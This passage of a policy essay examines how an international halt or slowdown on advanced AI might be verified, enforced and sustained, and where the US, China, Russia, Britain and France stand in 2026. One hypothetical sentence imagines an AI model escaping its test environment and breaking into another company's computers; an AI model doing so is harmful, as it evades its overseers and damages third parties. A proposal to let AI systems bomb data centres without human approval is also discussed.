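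The sceptics' best evidence, that no great power has given up its most decisive weapon, has the opposite weakness. It could count as five refusals, one for each permanent member, or as a single refusal, because each of them keeps its bombs partly because the others do. A simple formula due to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

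Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/7, or about 14 per cent, after five attempts with no successes, and at 1/3 after one failed attempt. The rule assumes that we know nothing else about the cases, so neither figure is a forecast for AI, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on how we count attempts.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat 1946 as only one case for the same reason, and recommend studying how the people involved reasoned rather than relying on the outcome. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* compares the history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which offers useful warnings but can't serve as a map.

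A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. The INF Treaty disproves the claim that rivals never admit inspectors to military sites, and the Soviet biological weapons programme disproves the idea that signing a treaty guarantees compliance. In all these cases, when great powers gave up a technology, they had another way to do most of what it did. Governments might give up superintelligence without a substitute if they believed that merely building it would destroy them, but none of these cases tests that, because no government ever believed that merely building the bomb would do so.

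| Case | Did the powers see a threat to all? | Did they expect to gain from the technology? | Was there a substitute? | Could they check compliance? | Did the restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Many scientists and some officials did; Stalin apparently did not | Yes, greatly | No | Only through inspections that Moscow refused | It never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly; they mainly feared the bomb in other hands | Yes, and the five kept theirs | American protection, for many of the others | Mostly, at declared sites | Yes, though four countries outside it have the bomb |
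| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Washington expected little, Moscow much more | Nuclear weapons | No | The treaty survives, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, from nuclear war | Some military advantage | Missiles at sea, on aircraft and of longer range | Yes | Until 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, though not to human survival | Modest profits | Yes, other chemicals | Yes, partly by sampling the air | Yes |
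| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Not to humanity as a whole | Little by then | Nuclear and better conventional weapons | Largely | Mostly, with violations by Syria and allegedly Russia |

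## Detecting cheating, enforcing the rules and keeping them in force

A government that wants a halt to AI has reason to fear that its rival would sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. If it stops while its rival carries on in secret, it may be worse off than if it had never signed, so it may refuse to sign even if it would prefer a halt to a race. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check.

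The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for a prisoner's dilemma show how much detection could help. A country gets 3 from mutual restraint, 4 if it races while its rival holds back, and 2 if both race. Suppose the rival has a chance d of catching a cheat early and responds by racing too. Cheating is then no better than restraint if

4(1 − d) + 2d ≤ 3, so d ≥ 1/2.

If an undetected cheat stood to gain 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be at least 7/8. The checks therefore need to be better if governments expect superintelligence to be more decisive.

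According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), governments might check many claims about one another, from the size of a training run to the safety tests a developer applied. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a training run over many small sites.

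### Counting the chips

People can easily copy and hide data and methods, so most plans start with AI chips, which are expensive and which few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, using machines from ASML. Inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

Inspecting chip factories would show how many chips were made and who first bought them, but it would miss chips sold before inspections began. Smugglers took thousands of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. China also has its own chipmakers, and inspectors would need access to their factories too.

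Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Under their draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. In his 2023 draft, Miotti relied on governments to report their own hardware and left the rules for outside investigators to later talks.

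A chip could also help prove its location. If a server in a known place sends it a signal and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and colleagues consider such remote checks immature, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update a chip's software. Counting chips needs no new technology, but in 2026 there was no international register of them.

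### Finding hidden data centres

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which makes a large data centre hard to hide. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city uses. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment without the owner's permission. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal the broad shape of a rival's programme but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing.

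They work badly against small sites. A thousand H100s need only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes, they could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the draft's main cap, in

10^24 / (9.9 × 10^17) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.

A country could therefore break the cap without building anything that looked unusual from above. How much this matters depends on what a model of that size can do. Companies have already trained dozens of such models without catastrophe, but better methods will make later models of the same size more capable.

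*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, reports an estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. The author thinks the American figure is probably similar. This share becomes more worrying as the total grows. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so 0.5 per cent of it in 2033 would equal about half of the 2030 total.

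### Checking what the chips are doing

Even at a registered site, inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, because the MIRI draft lets people keep running old models (inference) on the same chips that could train new ones. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls inside the chips might later allow fewer inspections.

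*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes three technical ways to verify compliance. Security features inside a chip could log its activity. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips to check it against what the owner declared. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a data centre had done in total. However, the paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the MIRI draft would regulate anyone with more than 16 chips.

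*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which taps feed data traffic to devices that fingerprint it. A fingerprint is a short code that hides the data but no longer matches if anyone alters it. Inspectors later choose a few records at random, and a computer cut off from outside networks repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. Nobody knows in advance which records inspectors will choose, so the owner can't falsify only those.

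Repeated sampling can catch a cheat even if a single check would often miss. In *Fides*, a software simulation of such a system, each round has roughly a 46 per cent chance of exposing a device that hides a little training among permitted work. Over ten rounds the chance rises to

1 − 0.54^10 ≈ 99.8 per cent.

The simulation uses artificial traffic, and its documentation says its classifier could not withstand a determined adversary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that checking only totals, such as the share of computation spent on training, would not be enough to expose covert development.

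Inspectors could also limit communication between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous updates, while chips that run one mostly send out text. If a rule held each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take

10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Some newer training methods compress the updates and send them less often. By a rough calculation, these methods could reduce the slowdown to about tenfold, which would hinder a cheat but not stop it.

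All these methods have to protect secrets as well as reveal violations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suited to road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, where programs could examine secret records without showing them to either government.

Baker and colleagues think engineers might design and install taps and other external devices after only months of focused effort. New features inside chips would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect people to find ways around both the external devices and the on-chip features until researchers make substantial progress.

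By the summer of 2026, engineers had begun to build pilots. The hardware company Amodo was working on one for a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site with a government-funded team that tried to defeat the checks. *Fides* reports that Amodo graded the 17 engineering jobs Plan A's approach requires and found that only four were active and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

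### Reports from insiders

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new hardware, and Baker and colleagues think governments could use them soonest. The MIRI draft relies on them to police research, which leaves little physical trace. They work best against large projects, because one informant can be enough. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that nobody would do so is

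0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

With 20 employees it is 82 per cent.

Employees don't decide independently whether to report cheating when the state punishes informers and their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large, yet it ran for some fifteen years before its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, described it to British officials in 1989. Under an AI treaty, American insiders would probably disclose more than Chinese ones, because they can go to courts and newspapers. The United States would therefore have more reason than China to insist on technical checks.

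### A cap that weakens every year

A fixed cap on computation would become less effective over time, even with perfect inspection. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, the requirement will fall by a factor of 3^3 = 27 in three years. A developer that obeyed a cap of 10^24 operations could then match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations at the start.

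The threefold figure is based on a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The table applies it to the MIRI draft's limits.

| Yearly gain | Value of the same computation after three years | Cap needed to keep capability level | Unmonitored chips allowed, instead of 16 |
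|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 operations | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 operations | 0.6 |
| 5.3 times | About 150 times | 6.7 × 10^21 operations | 0.1 |

At the middle estimate, inspectors would have to monitor every H100 within three years. The problem is smaller if, as some researchers think, most gains appear only in very large training runs, because a small hidden project would then benefit less. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

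One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Each cut would outlaw more ordinary work, and the rules would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Each cut would also reopen the negotiations, and under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block a cut.

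The draft's limits on research would prevent the gains from being made, but they would also take away some of scientists' freedom. Inspectors would have to find out what people were thinking about, which is much harder than counting chips, and they could miss a discovery outside the listed fields that greatly reduced the computation needed.

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress too, but it would make companies publish their methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that hidden projects could then use about 38 per cent of all AI progress, compared with 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy. The author accepts this because the strictest secrecy would leave outside experts with almost no information about safety. These percentages are informed guesses, but openness does conflict with security.

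### Punishing a great power

Detecting violations deters cheating only if somebody can respond. A permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto enforcement by the Council, so the other parties would have to act on their own authority against a state with nuclear weapons.

The regime's members could start by withdrawing benefits from a country that broke the rules, including chips, cloud services and access to the best permitted models. This would hurt Britain or France badly. It would hurt China less, since China already faces American limits on chip sales, and would do very little harm to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

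Sanctions give each side more leverage. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers depend on, and China and the United States soon agreed to a trade truce. But sanctions often work slowly, while a secret AI project might need only months. Three years of Western sanctions had not ended Russia's war in Ukraine.

The injured side could also retaliate in kind by resuming its own development. It would need nobody's permission, and the law of treaties allows a party to suspend a treaty after a serious breach. Retaliation would end the halt, however, and it would deter a cheat only if the victim could catch up in time. Any response has to satisfy

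time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the cheat needs to finish.

This is why the delay before a rival sees new work matters so much in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place could make the right-hand side too short.

### Threats of sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a doctrine proposed in 2025, each great power would deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Its proponents think this could be stable if governments told one another in advance how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities, and gave rivals enough visibility into them.

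Cyberattacks have a precedent. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced the centrifuges, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

An air strike on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Even a cyberattack could spread to military networks and look like the start of a larger war. The attacker would also have to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous, which is hard to tell from outside. A country that expected sabotage would have reason to scatter or bury its data centres, which would make them harder to inspect. The threat of sabotage may discourage an open race, but it is a poor way to punish a small or doubtful violation of a treaty.

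### States outside the five

Rules would be easier to enforce against a country with no veto, nuclear arsenal or chip industry. If the permanent members agreed, the Security Council could order sanctions that every UN member would have to apply, and the few companies that make advanced chips could stop supplying the country. The MIRI draft provides for export controls, visa bans, sanctions and, if these fail, action to disrupt the prohibited AI project. It argues that a deal between the United States and China would need such measures against other countries, because without them the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

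Enforcement has a mixed record even against weaker states. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under Security Council sanctions that began in 2006, and it has had help from Russia. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme. North Korea was willing to endure severe poverty to get the bomb, and a government that valued superintelligence as highly might do the same. Such a government would still need thousands of imported chips, which are harder to replace than uranium.

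India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but no veto on the UN Security Council. The five permanent members could pass sanctions against them but would hesitate to use force.

### Outlasting the governments that sign

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

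1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7 per cent a year,

and the agreement would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. A halt of several decades, which the MIRI draft allows for, would have poor odds on these terms. The risk might not be constant, though. It could fall as inspection became routine, or rise as the original alarm faded.

A ten-year agreement would last through at least two American presidential elections. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Senate approval would give an AI treaty more weight, but the Senate had also approved the ABM Treaty, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. China's policy could change too, perhaps with less warning to outsiders.

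Arms treaties usually let members withdraw after giving notice, three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six under the INF Treaty. Governments rarely sign without such a clause. With 100,000 H100s, a state that had withdrawn could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the MIRI cap in about 12 days. The notice period would have to provide nearly all the warning, so negotiators would have reason to make it long and to keep inspectors on site until it ended.

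Members may also leave because they feel cheated. Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty to ban the weapons. Almost all of them stayed in the older treaty, perhaps because few wanted a bomb. If the promised benefits of an AI halt never arrived, its members would be harder to keep than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would become more tempting as chips got cheaper.

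### Would a long halt end in a faster race?

Plan A has started a dispute over whether a failed agreement could be worse than none. It holds back software while the world goes on building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, compares the extra chips to fuel that would feed a fire if the deal collapsed. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the explosion would be

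5^2 = 25 times faster in 2033

5^4 = 625 times faster in 2040.

Work that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also adopt every published technique the regime had banned. How much worse this would be depends on how dangerous the race already was. Someone who thought an ordinary race was 99 per cent likely to cause extinction would have little to lose from speeding it up, but someone who put the risk at 10 per cent might have a great deal to lose.

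Plan A would make the extra capacity easy to destroy. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If the deal failed, both countries would fall back on chip reserves that reflected the balance between them before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that an owner unable to defend its data centres would destroy them rather than let its rival seize them.

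Forethought doubts that the two sides could detect a violation and destroy the data centres quickly enough, and doubts even more that leaders would give the order. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Carrying out the threat would weaken China, because by 2040 the United States would have less than twice China's computing power under the deal, but about ten times as much after both fell back on their reserves. The two would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and so lose most of the physical economy.

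Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then ruin two economies before anyone checked it.

Another option is to cut chip production. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. If an agreement like this collapsed, the race would start with far fewer chips. Governments could also allow more construction later, but would find it very hard to demolish what they had already built. A stricter version would dismantle existing factories and their machines, and let the world's stock of chips wear out.

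Plan A's supporters reply that governments can guard chips but not ideas, so software advances would leak to hidden projects. Extra computing power also lets developers use less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in readable text. Hidden chips also matter more when legal ones are scarce. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A's later years, but it might be decisive in a world that had scrapped most of its chips.

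*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by caps, and 95 per cent with a well-executed Plan A. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because it assumes the plan goes as intended, and the same essay gives a slowdown only even odds of lasting ten years in good condition.

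Because the MIRI draft restricts research and allows a cap on chip production, fewer chips and research advances would accumulate while it was in force. If it collapsed after a few years, the AI race would probably resume at closer to its present speed. But investors in chips and data centres would have strong reasons to press for its repeal before there was evidence that it could work.

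## Where the five permanent members stand

The dispute over how an AI agreement might collapse is premature. By late November 2026, none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had proposed halting AI development, or even slowing it. All five say that AI carries risks, but they mean different risks and disagree about who should make the rules.

The Trump administration now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence" or "SI" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). An American official who mentions the risks of SI may therefore be talking about ordinary chatbots.

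### Four meetings of the Security Council

The Council first met formally to discuss AI on 18 July 2023, with Britain in the chair. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that AI would affect every country and that the world urgently needed to shape how it was governed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the technology to private companies alone.

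China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest to calling for a halt when he said humanity should keep the ability to "press the pause button" at critical moments. Keeping that ability would not require developers to stop, since they could fit every system with a reliable off switch and keep building more powerful ones. Zhang also accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' progress to preserve their own technological dominance, an obvious reference to American controls on chip exports. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. He thought specialists should debate it first, for several years if necessary.

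The United States chaired the next meeting, in December 2024, during the last weeks of the Biden administration. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, argued for international norms on the safe use of AI and cited a General Assembly resolution that the United States had sponsored that March. By the meeting of September 2025, American policy had reversed. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Russia's delegate warned about an AI race. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, was on the horizon.

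On 23 September 2026, the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio. The two company heads warned of a danger to everyone (Associated Press, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*). Britain and France called for international rules, and China called for closer cooperation. The United States, where both companies are based, rejected any new global governance structures.

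None of these meetings produced a resolution, but they made some fears public. Each delegation knows that the others heard them, so the five governments are a little closer to common knowledge of those fears than they were in 2023. However, a government that planned to race could have given most of the same speeches, so each government's actions at home are better evidence of where it stands.

### The United States

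American officials mostly describe the danger from AI as coming from China. Discussing the threat to the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which would require continued development.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at November's Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, he called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted it had "some bad elements". He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A longer extract in Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання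 ШІ* includes his promise not to let such controls happen.

Trump's tone changed at the White House on 20 November, when he told reporters "Problem is, it may be too super" and announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't explain what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had already told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if the rules would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

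These statements can be reconciled, because Trump's objection to rules made by a global body does not cover a bargain between two presidents. His position therefore leaves more room for a treaty that begins with the United States and China than for a Security Council resolution. But his condition about value would exclude most versions of a halt, because American investors expect better models.

At home, his administration prefers voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally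 binding, but no court can enforce it. A company could also comply fully and still train a larger model every year.

The administration has made binding rules about AI mainly to restrain China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, so his department is both negotiating with China about AI and trying to slow China down.

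The United States has opposed even advisory bodies at the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, which has no power to regulate. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. An American government that won't accept a panel of experts is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, although it might if China had to admit them too.

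### China

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than American leaders do. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. A national safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the dangers. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

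These texts describe a danger to humanity as a whole, which is the framing a halt needs. But Chinese officials also worry about American dominance. During his September visit to Washington, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained afterwards that a fair relationship means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that America must stay ahead.

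China accepts international institutions, particularly ones it helps to design. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). At home, it regulates chatbots and requires labels on AI-generated content.

None of this slows China's development of AI. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 per cent of the economy and society by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can.

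It is difficult to tell how sincere the Chinese warnings are, since China is behind in AI and would gain from limits on the leader. Asia Times reports that several Chinese commentators were similarly suspicious of the United States and thought it had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. An offer to open Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors would be better evidence of sincerity, as the Soviet Union's decision to allow American seismic stations at its nuclear test site was in 1986. Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to open its data centres in this way.

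### Russia

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In December 2023 he said that nobody could stop AI from developing and that Russia should therefore try to be among the leaders. He has also called it unacceptable for foreign companies to monopolise the technology. The danger he describes is mainly that Russia will depend on other countries for AI.

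Russia has resisted binding rules that its own forces might have to obey. In December 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution for more talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The resolution passed by 166 to 3. Russia also objected in 2023 that AI wasn't ready for the Security Council, which would have kept the subject off the Council's agenda if the other members had agreed.

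Russia's warning about an AI race suggests that Moscow sees some danger in the competition between the other powers, but the warning falls short of supporting a halt. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the three leaders' first meeting together, but they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

Because Russia would lose comparatively little from a halt, it might allow a resolution to pass in exchange for something it wants more, such as relief from Western sanctions. But it might also see a long AI race between its two larger rivals as useful. Russia has made too few public statements to tell which is more likely.

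### Britain

Britain has done a good deal to get loss of control of AI into official texts. In November 2023 it held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which says that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and lists "unintended issues of control" among the causes. Every permanent member except Russia signed, and so accepted in writing that people might lose control of AI, though the declaration obliges them to do little about it.

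After the summit, Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Much of its access to these models depends on the consent of the companies that build them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but two years after it took office no such law was in force.

Britain has avoided a quarrel with Washington over AI. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, saying that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Seven months later the two countries signed a technology agreement alongside about £31 billion of promised investment by American companies. Britain can call for international rules at the Security Council without risking the agreement or the investment, but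 voting for a halt that Washington opposed would put both at risk.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, after the United States. All five permanent members belong to it, so Britain could ask them to agree on common tests for advanced models or on a way to report accidents. Britain has staff who know how to run such tests. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. How much Britain can attempt will depend partly on what Trump and Xi settle at the December summit in Miami, before the handover. They are due to meet there for the fourth time this year, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

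### France

France wants international rules and a large AI industry of its own. When President Macron hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. About sixty countries, including France and China, signed the summit's declaration in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI. The declaration contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text.

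France is the only one of the five subject to a law that can keep a powerful general-purpose model off the market because of its risks. The European Union's AI Act normally requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to assess and reduce its "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the official code of practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from sale in Europe.

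The Act still permits AI development while regulating it. Its threshold is ten times higher than the cap in the MIRI draft treaty, and it exempts military systems. France was also a reluctant supporter. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of large models should follow codes of conduct with no penalties at first, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. A halt would probably meet similar reluctance, since France has tended to favour international rules more than rules that would hold back a French company.

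### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The only talks that could lead directly to a halt are between the United States and China. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned meeting the first such dialogue under Trump. The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams met just before Xi's visit to Washington.

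Each government published its own account at the end of the visit. The White House, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), matches it almost sentence by sentence, but calls the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange in November. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

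Neither account defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel or sets a time limit for a warning. These omissions matter more than the wording of the name. Suppose an American model escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese company's computers. Washington might see this as an embarrassing accident and prefer to fix it privately, while Beijing might suspect an attack. The channel would help only if the Americans reported the escape before the Chinese traced it, which would mean admitting a failure to their main rival. The AI agreement is seventh of eight items in the Chinese list.

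Bessent set out broader aims in a speech in early November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

The leaders discussed AI there on 19 November, so in a loose sense the promised exchange took place, though neither government has announced a separate session of officials that month. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

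Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would go further than the 2024 promise to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, because it would also cover conventional war. But the 2024 promise appeared in both governments' accounts, whereas VOA found no written statement containing the new one. Xi's published remark about human control doesn't mention armed forces.

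Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action, since a swarm of drones might make a thousand small attacks, none major by itself. They would also have to decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds is really involved. Seven weeks before the meeting, the American secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

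### A first step, or the limit of what the rivalry allows

Optimists can point to the Cold War. In the summer of 1958, American, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for nearly three years. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Even modest steps like technical talks and a hotline help the people who run them get to know one another and learn which checks would work. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, negotiators could use the same tests to define what a treaty forbids.

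The change in Trump's language also supports the optimists' case. He had rejected guardrails, but within days of a meeting with Xi he was announcing joint ones. He seems to set China policy largely by himself, so another conversation could move him further.

On a pessimistic reading, the summits serve mainly to protect trade, and both governments will discuss only what leaves the race untouched. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, reached a similar conclusion about the May summit in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which predicted that later meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Bessent more or less confirmed this in November, when he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Meanwhile the competition got worse. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures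 against the new chip rule, and The Straits Times described Xi's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to stop further controls.

The Cold War precedents are weaker than they appear. The hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened the two leaders, and that fear may have produced both. The treaty also allowed underground testing, and the superpowers went on to build many more weapons. Nor does having a line guarantee that anyone will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

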